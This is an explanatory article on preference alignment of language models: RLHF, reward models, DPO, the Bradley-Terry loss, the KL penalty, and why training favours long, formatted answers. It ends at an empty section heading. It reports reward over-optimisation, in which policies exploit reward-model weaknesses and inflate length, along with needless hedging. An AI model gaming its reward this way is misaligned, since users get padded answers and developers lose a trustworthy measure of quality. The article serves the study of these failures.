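# Preference alignment of language models: what it optimises, why it favours long and heavily formatted answers, and how it changes perceived quality

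## What preference alignment is

Preference alignment trains a language model on judgements of which of two or more answers is better. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that build chat assistants such as ChatGPT collect these judgements from people, other language models or both, and adjust the assistant to produce the preferred kind of answer more often. If the training works, people choose the assistant's answers more often, but those answers are not necessarily more correct or useful, because length and layout also influence people's choices.

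### Predicting text and answering a request

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. It therefore continues a request as it would any other text. Given the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a white shirt?", it may well write the rest of a household forum post, since such posts often open with a sentence like this: "I knocked over a glass last night and it's my husband's favourite. I've tried salt already. Thanks in advance!" An assistant would write something like "Blot the stain with a clean cloth, without rubbing. Rinse it from the back with cold water, then dab on a mixture of washing-up liquid and hydrogen peroxide, wait half an hour and wash the shirt as usual." (Both outputs are invented examples.) The forum post is a good prediction of what follows the question, but it doesn't help the user remove the stain.

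In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which presented OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) drew the same distinction between predicting the next token of a web page and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Making a base model larger improves its predictions but does not automatically make it follow instructions more helpfully or safely.

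A base model probably already has much of what it needs to answer as an assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) got a plain language model to behave like an assistant without further training. They put 14 fictional conversations, which two of the researchers had written ad hoc and which came to about 4,600 words in all, before the user's request, and the model continued in the same manner. This suggests that a good part of alignment training consists of changing which possible continuations a model tends to produce.

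### From examples to preferences

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further to imitate example answers that people have written or selected. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote these answers, many of them to prompts from users of OpenAI's commercial service. After SFT, the model answers the question about the shirt instead of continuing the forum post.

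Training a model to imitate example answers has limits, though. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the field, notes that tone, politeness and creativity are hard to capture in a single correct answer. Examples also show the model acceptable answers without showing it worse ones. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write the ideal answer themselves.

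Suppose the fine-tuned model produces two answers about the shirt. One is the short paragraph above. The other has a heading, a cheerful opening sentence, eight bullet points with the key words in bold, and a closing section on how to avoid stains. A rater (anyone who compares answers, whether a paid annotator or a user who votes) picks one. The two answers, labelled as chosen and rejected, form a preference pair.

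The layout of the longer answer depends on Markdown, a set of typed marks that a chat window renders as lists, bold text and headings. Two asterisks on either side of a word make it bold. The model produces these marks as tokens, so training can make them more or less frequent, as it can with words. When a rater picks the longer answer for its content, that choice also counts in favour of its formatting, whether or not the rater intends it.

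People can't judge every answer that a model produces during training, so developers usually train a second model, called the reward model, on the preference pairs. It gives each answer a score that predicts raters' choices. The model that the developer wants to improve is called the policy, and is treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, which is the model before preference training. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shorter method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

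Askell and colleagues also tested when learning from comparisons beats imitation. They trained models of different sizes both ways and measured how accurately each recognised the better answer. Learning from comparisons was clearly better for tasks whose answers range in quality, such as summarisation. The two methods differed little when answers could only pass or fail, as with code run against a test.

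To check whether training has worked, developers compare the new model's answers with another model's and compute a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer is preferred. Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on paid raters, who preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a base model more than a hundred times its size. Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers now often use an LLM judge, a language model that compares the answers instead.

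### Whose preferences

Preference alignment aims to make a language model's behaviour match the stated preferences of particular raters working under particular instructions. This is narrower than some other uses of "alignment" in AI research, which extend to the agreement of a very powerful system with human values in general. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns the model with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and the researchers themselves, rather than with any broader notion of "human values".

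OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who had to pass a screening test, and more than 96% of the prompt data was in English. To check whether the result depended on these contractors, the researchers hired a second group of raters who had contributed nothing to the training data. The second group preferred InstructGPT to the base model GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. This suggests that the model had not merely learned the quirks of its trainers. It is weaker evidence about the general public, since both groups came from the same vendors.

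Askell and colleagues at Anthropic defined an aligned assistant as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They conceded that all three criteria are somewhat subjective and that whoever deploys a model has to take responsibility for how it interprets them. They wrote that a helpful assistant should do its task "as concisely and efficiently as possible", which can conflict with alignment in the narrower sense of matching raters' preferences. If raters reliably choose the eight-bullet answer about the shirt, a model that always produces it matches their preferences but is not as concise as it could be.

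### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Ouyang and colleagues trace the method to Christiano and colleagues, who developed it in 2017 to train simple robots in simulation and programs that played Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019, to continue a text in a given style and to summarise, and Stiennon and colleagues took summarisation further in 2020. InstructGPT extended the method to a broad range of written instructions in 2022, and ChatGPT followed that November. OpenAI's launch post (2022) described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained by the same methods with slightly different data: trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and later ranked alternative replies from the model.

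In the same post, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT was "often excessively verbose" and overused certain phrases. Ouyang and colleagues had already listed long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's faults. OpenAI attributed the problem to bias in the training data, since "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive", and to over-optimisation, which means continuing to raise the reward model's score after real quality has stopped rising with it. OpenAI did not claim that the longer answers were in fact more comprehensive. It gave this diagnosis of its own product in a list of limitations, without reporting measurements of either cause or saying how much each contributed.

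It also described a model that is now outdated, and OpenAI has since added a notice that ChatGPT has evolved substantially. The complaints still apply to newer models, however. *GLM-5* (2026), the developers' report on an open model, observes that optimisation on model-generated answers alone drifts toward a recognisable style, "often verbose, formulaic", which the developers countered by adding answers from human experts. Over-optimisation also persists. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model is smaller or less capable than the policy. NVIDIA responded by building a bigger reward model.

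### The preference stage in 2026

In 2022 OpenAI wrote that during reinforcement learning "there's currently no source of truth". Developers now have one for some tasks, because a program can run code against tests or compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. The result serves as the reward, so no rater is needed. Developers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and it makes up much of the training done after the base model is built.

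Another NVIDIA report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes a current pipeline that combines such rewards and preferences. After SFT, the larger of the two models, Super, goes through reinforcement learning on both at once, with a program checking some answers and a reward model scoring others. NVIDIA trains several specialist copies from a checkpoint of that run, including one for software agents, one for reasoning and one for chat, called the "alignment teacher". The alignment teacher learns mainly by RLHF. Its reward model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, and it compares every answer with a fixed answer from another open model, Gemma 4. Finally, NVIDIA trains Super to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to Super's answers, using each specialist for prompts in its own field. The alignment teacher covers 20% of the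 prompts in the first round of this training and 30% in the second, where no other specialist covers more.

Other developers order the training stages differently. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the preceding model in the series, NVIDIA used preference rewards alongside the checkable ones, then ran a separate RLHF stage near the end, after the training on software engineering. The GLM-5 developers likewise put what they call human-style alignment after reinforcement learning on reasoning and agent tasks. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the reverse order for the open research models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which were trained with SFT, then DPO, then verifiable rewards.

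OLMo 3 also illustrates how far AI feedback has replaced human feedback. Its DPO stage uses 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and another 125,000 produced by a fixed heuristic. AI feedback is attractive because it scales, but according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy may inherit the judge's biases. If an LLM judge favours long answers, it can pass that preference on to a new model with no human rater involved.

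Some models get no preference training. NVIDIA post-trained Lightning, the smaller model in its latest report, with only supervised fine-tuning and verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after the base-model stage, says this is common for reasoning and agent work where a program can check the result. Preference training is still used where no program can do so, which includes much of what people ask of a chat assistant, such as advice, explanation, drafting and conversation.

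There a developer must also use preferences to measure the result. NVIDIA computes a win rate on 3,713 prompts, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as LLM judge and a correction for answer length. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports a win rate of 52.67% for Super and 34.27% for Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model more than four times as large. The report also gives ratings from Text Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from different models. With an adjustment for style, the two models are about level, at 1420 and 1426 points. Without it, Ultra leads by 1445 to 1413. Super's ratings are preliminary and rest on only 2,328 votes, but so far people's votes don't show the large gap found with the LLM judge.

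## How comparisons between answers become a training objective

OpenAI gave enough detail about how it made InstructGPT for a reader to trace how a rater's choice between answers affects the model. InstructGPT is now obsolete, but developers still train on preference pairs with the same mathematics or close variants.

### Collecting the comparisons

OpenAI's 40 or so contractors ranked answers to 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers. Ouyang and colleagues report that about 57% were open-ended writing and brainstorming, while about 18% were classification and question answering. Most prompts therefore had no answer key for checking a rater's choice.

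A rater saw between four and nine answers to each prompt. The rater gave each answer a mark from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or expressed a moral judgement, and then ranked all the answers. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so ranking is much quicker than comparing pairs one at a time. But each answer appears in several pairs, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, fitting its training pairs at the expense of new ones. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented the overfitting.

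Raters often disagreed. Those who produced the training data agreed with one another in 72.6% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The second group, whose choices OpenAI kept out of training, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. Researchers who compared summaries in the earlier project by Stiennon and colleagues agreed only about 73% of the time, so careless contract work probably does not explain the disagreement. To save money, OpenAI collected only one person's label for most comparisons, so it is usually impossible to tell from the data whether other raters would have made the same choice.

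### What a team has to decide

Developers who collect comparisons today face the same decisions as OpenAI did, including who should compare the answers, but they have more options. Experts can spot errors that others miss, but they are expensive. Paid crowd workers are cheaper but may lack the expertise for some prompts, which OpenAI generally told its raters to skip. Neither group wrote the prompts, so both must guess what the user wanted. Users know what they wanted, but they choose their own questions and follow no common standard. LLM judges can label far more pairs than people can, but they have their own biases.

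The team also decides which models supply the answers. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between answers from models trained only with SFT, with some from models already trained by reinforcement learning. The choice matters because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on. As the policy changes, its answers become less like those answers, and the team may need to collect new comparisons.

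Developers also have to decide how to handle ties. OpenAI encouraged its raters to mark answers of similar quality as tied, then dropped the ties before training the reward model. Other set-ups don't allow ties. A prompt printed in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) asks which of two responses is more helpful and allows only "A" or "B". If the content of two answers is equally good, a forced choice has to rest on something else, and length and layout are the obvious candidates. Developers can instead change the training objective so that it uses ties, as in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024).

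Raters' choices also depend on their written instructions. While collecting training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation it reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what the researchers "really care about".

Even sensible instructions to raters can have unwanted effects. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed the factors involved, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that such hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", or honesty about what one doesn't know. Raters may therefore have favoured answers that hedged, which would have taught the reward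 model to score hedging highly.

### From choices to scores

To learn from these choices, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

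P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here exp(r) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power r, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the eight-bullet answer about the wine stain scores 3 and the short one scores 2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that raters choose the eight-bullet answer 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

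The prediction depends only on the difference between two scores, so 103 and 102 give the same prediction as any other pair one point apart. Comparisons therefore determine the scores only up to a constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Advice on stains and a poem that both score 3 aren't necessarily equally good. The model also assumes that all answers to a prompt lie on a single scale. If most raters prefer A to B and B to C, it must predict that most prefer A to C, but a group of people with different tastes can easily prefer C to A.

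Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made become as probable as possible. For each preference pair it reduces this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss uses the natural logarithm. If the eight-bullet answer leads by 1 point and the rater chooses it, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chooses the short answer, the loss is 1.31, and training makes a larger correction. The size of the correction equals the probability the model gave to the choice the rater didn't make, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. If raters choose the eight-bullet answer 73% of the time, the more frequent small corrections and the less frequent large ones cancel out, and the gap stays at 1. The score gap therefore measures how often raters choose an answer, but not why they choose it or how much better it is.

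OpenAI built its reward model from a language model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers removed the final layer, which produces the probabilities for the next token, and trained the model to output a single score instead. They avoided a version with 175 billion parameters because training it could be unstable.

They also trained reward models on four-fifths of the raters and tested them on the rest. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters whose other choices were in the training data, and 69.6% of choices by new raters. Disagreement among raters limits how accurate any such model can be. If any two raters agree 72.6% of the time, a model that always predicted the more popular answer would be right between 73% and 84% of the time. The lower figure applies if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, and the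 higher one if they disagree to the same degree on every pair. The reward models were therefore fairly close to the limit, and much of their remaining error reflected differences between people.

### What the policy is trained to do

The next step uses the scores to change the policy. RLHF looks for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over prompts x and over the policy's own answers y:

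average reward r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model, π_ref. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's answers, where π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to answer y given prompt x. The divergence is zero if these two probabilities are equal for every answer.

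The number β sets how heavily training penalises the model for moving away from the reference model. OpenAI used 0.02 for InstructGPT. At that value, the penalty for making an answer ten times as probable as it was under the reference model is 0.02 × ln 10, or about 0.05 points of reward, so a small advantage in score is enough to outweigh the penalty for a large change in behaviour.

A formula gives the policy that solves this problem exactly:

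π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Under the optimal policy, the probability of each answer is proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that only the two answers about the wine stain are possible, that the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and that the reward model scores the eight-bullet answer 1 point higher because 73% of raters choose it. With β at 1, the optimal policy produces the eight-bullet answer 73% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.5 the figure is 88%, and with β at 0.1 it is over 99.9%. A low β therefore turns a majority preference among raters into nearly uniform behaviour in the model, even though the reward model in this example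 predicts the raters' choices perfectly.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. Two reward models that rank all answers identically can therefore lead to different policies. Training normally stops before the policy reaches the theoretical optimum, so the formula describes the direction in which the objective pushes the policy, not the exact behaviour of a finished model.

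### One step of reinforcement learning

Nobody can compute Z(x), because the number of possible answers is astronomically large. Developers therefore approach the optimum by trial and error. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeats the following steps:

1. The policy writes an answer to each of 512 prompts, picking tokens at random according to its own probabilities.
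2. The reward model reads each prompt and finished answer and gives one score.
3. The program compares the policy's probability for each token with the reference model's, and subtracts the penalty from the reward.
4. Another network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect at each point in the answer. The difference between the actual result and this estimate, called the advantage, shows whether the answer turned out better or worse than expected.
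5. The program makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved about 20% from its value in step 1. This limit, called clipping, keeps a single batch of answers from changing the policy too much.

The updated policy then answers the next batch of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues repeated this for 500 batches, producing 256,000 answers, or about eight for each of 31,000 prompts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* stresses that RLHF is more than supervised fine-tuning with a different loss, because the policy learns from answers it has just produced, and the distribution of those answers keeps changing. Some newer work replaces PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no value function and instead compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the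 same prompt.

The reward model gives one score to the whole answer, after it is finished. If the eight-bullet answer scores higher than expected, that score alone doesn't show whether the useful advice or the bold type raised it. Training can separate their effects only by using many different answers, and only if the reward model scores those answers differently.

InstructGPT's objective had a third term, which mixed in some of the original training on ordinary text. Reinforcement learning alone made the model worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, and the third term reduced this damage. Raising β to a hundred times its usual value did not undo it, which suggests that a penalty for moving away from the reference model does not by itself protect the model's earlier abilities.

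### Doing without the reward model

RLHF needs several large models in memory at once and can be unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can pursue the same objective with ordinary training on preference pairs. Their derivation of DPO starts from the formula for the optimal policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

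r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The formula for r still contains Z(x), but Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a preference pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so Z(x) cancels out when we substitute the formula into it. The result gives the probability that a rater chooses one answer over the other entirely in terms of probabilities that language models can compute.

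The last step is to replace the unknown optimal policy with the policy in training, π, and to use the same loss as for a reward model:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

The quantity β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] acts as the answer's score, and researchers call it the implicit reward. An answer has a high implicit reward if the policy is much more likely to produce it than the reference model is.

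At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and each answer has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. If β is 0.1, predicting a 73% preference for the chosen answer requires the policy to raise that answer's probability, relative to the rejected one's, by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Small changes to each token can produce this factor because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens, making each about 5% more probable is enough.

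Each DPO update makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so, and gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and replying in short dialogues. Those models are old and small by today's standards, but the method is still in use, for example in OLMo 3.

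The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards, so it can fall even while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Researchers have often observed this in practice. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, which no rater has judged.

DPO usually works from a fixed collection of pairs, while PPO generates new answers throughout training. If other models wrote the answers in the collection, the reference model may assign them low probability. Rafailov and colleagues therefore recommend first fine-tuning it on the chosen answers. This shifts the reference model towards the style of those answers before DPO begins, and DPO can then amplify any remaining differences between chosen and rejected answers, including length.

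### What the objective leaves out

RLHF and DPO both favour whole answers that raters are predicted to choose. Neither has a separate term for truth or brevity. A false statement lowers an answer's score only if raters tend to notice it and mind, and being concise helps only to the extent that raters prefer it. Other traits that raters like, such as confidence or agreement with the user, can also raise the score.

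The penalty for moving away from the reference model does not fill these gaps. It discourages answers the reference model would rarely give, whether they are good or bad. Developers can add more of what they want to the objective, but the standard version relies on raters' judgments to capture it.

The objective also averages over raters who disagree. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer the eight-bullet answer and 40% always prefer the short one. The reward model is trained on a 60% preference and scores the eight-bullet answer 0.41 points higher. It would learn the same gap if every rater chose the eight-bullet answer six times out of ten. If β is 0.1 and the reference model produces both answers equally often, the optimal policy writes the eight-bullet answer 98% of the time. Few people will mind if everyone's preference varies, but if they are split into two fixed groups, 40% of them almost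 always get the answer they like less.

Ouyang and colleagues recognised this problem, writing that following the average rater may be wrong where a text particularly affects a minority, and that one might want to give that minority more weight. Their raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers also influenced the raters' choices by writing the instructions and settling doubtful cases in a shared chat room, as did OpenAI's customers by supplying the prompts. One remedy the paper suggests is a model that can adapt to the preferences of different groups.

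Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, measured how much individuals' preferences differ from the average. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers to their own questions. Of 13,383 users in a dataset published in 2023, they selected the 115 who had voted at least 25 times. They ranked the models by each user's votes alone and compared that ranking with the one based on everyone's votes, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

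With the Bradley-Terry model, this time scoring language models instead of answers, the average correlation was only 0.04, and for 57% of users it was below 0.1. With Elo ratings, a system from chess that updates the scores after every contest, the average was 0.43, and individual users ranged from −0.32 to 0.90. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most users and suggest that the Bradley-Terry model is more sensitive to individual taste.

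Noise may explain at least as much. The selected users had asked 59 different questions on average, but the dataset's 20 models form 190 possible pairs, so most users never saw most of the pairs. With so few votes, a Bradley-Terry score can become extreme because a model won or lost its only two contests, whereas an Elo rating starts from a common value and moves by at most 32 points per vote. Even users with identical tastes would produce personal rankings that differed from the overall one. The same people's votes gave 0.04 with one method and 0.43 with the other, so the result depends heavily on the method of calculation.

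Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict each user's ratings from the topics and writing style of their questions. Compared with assuming the average ratings, this reduced the error by 35% for Elo and by 12% for Bradley-Terry. That would be better evidence of real differences between people, since noise shouldn't be predictable. But they tested the predictions on only 18 users, and they had chosen the design of the predicting networks by its performance on the same 18, which tends to make predictions look more accurate than they are. People's preferences surely differ, as the disagreement among OpenAI's raters also suggests, but probably by less than a correlation of 0.04 implies.

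### When the score keeps rising and quality doesn't

The reward model makes errors in predicting what raters will choose, and a policy trained to score highly will sooner or later exploit them. This over-optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), now a standard reference, measured the effect using a large reward model in place of human raters, because asking people to judge answers at every stage of training would have cost too much. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers used those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers to score well on the proxies and scored the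 results with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the proxy's score went on rising, while the gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. With d as the square root of the divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

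best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a / (2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt. It still predicted the gold score well when they tested it on up to 60,000.

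Larger proxies and more comparisons led to a higher peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance.

Random error in the proxy explains part of this. The highest-scoring of many answers is likely to be good, but the proxy is also likely to have overrated it. If the proxy's errors vary as much as real quality does, and both follow a normal distribution, only half of each point gained in the proxy score reflects better quality. But with random error alone, real quality would still rise, only more slowly than the proxy score, so something else must have made the gold score fall.

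*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes the two usual explanations for overoptimization. One is that the policy's answers become unlike any in the reward model's training data, and the reward model scores some of them too highly. The other is that the reward model has learned to give high scores to features that merely tend to accompany good answers, so the policy can produce those features without the quality.

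The raters in the experiment were themselves a model, and a gold model doesn't reproduce people's choices perfectly, so the gold score isn't the same as real quality. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, which used a similar set-up with a more recent model, the gold model predicted 75.2% of the choices in its validation data. More importantly for length and formatting, the experiment detects only errors that the gold model doesn't share. If people like needlessly long answers, the score from a gold model trained on their choices will probably keep rising as answers get longer. A developer can therefore avoid over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' sense and still end up with a model whose answers are too long.

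Their finding that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters over-optimised to about the same extent may not hold for current models. NVIDIA has seen the problem grow with the size of the policy. Today's policies are far larger and much more heavily trained than those in the experiment, which may account for the difference.

The value of the penalty is also not fully settled. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the answers at any given distance from that point. They warned that this might depend on their training settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared RLHF with a method that has no reference model and found that the usual penalty kept training stable, while the other method could over-optimise severely. The two findings are compatible, since limiting drift is useful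 even if stopping training at the right moment would work as well.

DPO over-optimises too, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used DPO and two related methods to train models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. The win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. With a weak penalty on that movement, the win rate often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. How accurately DPO's implicit reward picked out the chosen answer had little or no relation to the win rate, so a developer can't use that accuracy to decide when to stop training. These models are also old and small, and the largest was the least prone to the problem.

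In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the limit depends on the amount of preference data. They repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. They used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score reached as the number of answers increased. That peak grew roughly in line with the square root of log M, which increases by a factor of only 1.4 over this 500-fold range, so collecting more comparisons brings steadily smaller returns.

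Their theory explains why. Suppose that the real quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that the policy may move only a divergence of K from the reference model. Then, leaving aside how far comparisons for one prompt help with another, the possible gain is at most about

s × √(2 × the smaller of K and log M)

If the allowed divergence K is smaller than log M, where M is the number of comparisons, the developer has learned more from the raters than the policy is allowed to use. If K is larger, the policy can move further than the data supports and may over-optimise. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This gives developers a basis for choosing a limit they otherwise set by trial and error.

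The exact shape of the curve is less certain. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well, and slightly better once the researchers added realistic noise that changed about a third of the labels. Both versions imply steeply diminishing returns. Growth in proportion to M or to its square root fitted far worse. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human raters or by training a policy.

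## Why training makes answers longer

Raters choose the longer of two answers slightly more often. A reward model trained on their choices learns to score longer answers higher, and optimising the policy against those scores can then make it write much longer answers than the ones raters compared. DPO has a similar effect. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so some of the extra length may be an improvement.

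### A small lean in the data

People's preference for longer answers is slight in two widely used datasets of human choices. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), people compared replies from an AI assistant. In OpenAI's TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset, they compared short summaries of Reddit posts. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) report the average lengths in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Chosen answers average 79.6 tokens in HH and rejected ones 75.7, while in TL;DR the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. The gap of about 4 tokens in HH is tiny compared with the variation between answers, which has a standard deviation of about 74 tokens.

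Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, counted pairs instead of averaging lengths. The chosen answer was the longer one in 58% of their HH test pairs. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found similar figures in three other datasets:

- WebGPT contains 19,600 comparisons that people made between long answers to open questions. The chosen answer is longer in 55.7% of pairs.
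- Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum StackExchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as chosen. It is longer in 59.6% of pairs.
- RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of chat replies that a language model wrote under contrasting instructions. The rejected reply may come from an instruction to be unhelpful, for example. The chosen reply is longer in 63.1% of pairs.

The bias toward longer replies is largest in RLCD, where nobody compared the replies, so raters' taste can't be its only source. The way a team produces its pairs also matters. For example, a model told to be unhelpful may write less.

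### Length as a shortcut for the reward model

Length is one of the easiest patterns for a reward model to learn, because detecting it takes no knowledge of the subject. A program that always picked the longer answer would match the raters' choice on 58% of the HH test pairs. Zhao and colleagues point out that this can make a reward model look better than it is. A model that relies on length does very well on that majority of pairs, which raises its overall accuracy even if it cannot judge the content.

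Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each of their three datasets. The WebGPT model predicted 61.5% of choices correctly, only about 6 points better than always picking the longer answer. The Stack model predicted 70% correctly and the RLCD model 80%. They then had a language model write eight answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation between length and score. It averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD, where 1 would mean that the score rises in a straight line with length. These correlations are much higher than one would expect from data in which the shorter answer wins about four times in ten.

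Singhal and colleagues tracked how far the reward model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one in individual pairs over several rounds of training. For most pairs the difference stayed close to zero, so the model barely learned to tell the answers apart. When it did make a confident prediction, it usually favoured the longer answer, whether or not it was the chosen one. Reward models seem to learn little from most pairs about what makes an answer good, and to rely on length instead. Using a reward model with 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion improved accuracy only slightly.

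The researchers also removed pairs from the training data until the chosen answer was shorter as often as it was longer. On WebGPT the correlation with length disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance, which suggests that the original reward model had learned little besides length. On Stack the correlation also disappeared, but accuracy was still 61.9%, so that reward model had learned something else as well. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, falling from 0.67 to 0.62. A reward model can therefore learn to favour length even when the training data contains as many shorter chosen answers as longer ones.

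The advantage of adding length shrinks as answers get longer. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve relating score to length in newer reward models, which they built from the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. The score rose almost in a straight line for short answers, levelled off for longer ones, and in some cases fell slightly for very long ones. A policy that starts with short answers therefore has the most to gain from lengthening them.

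### How optimisation enlarges the lean

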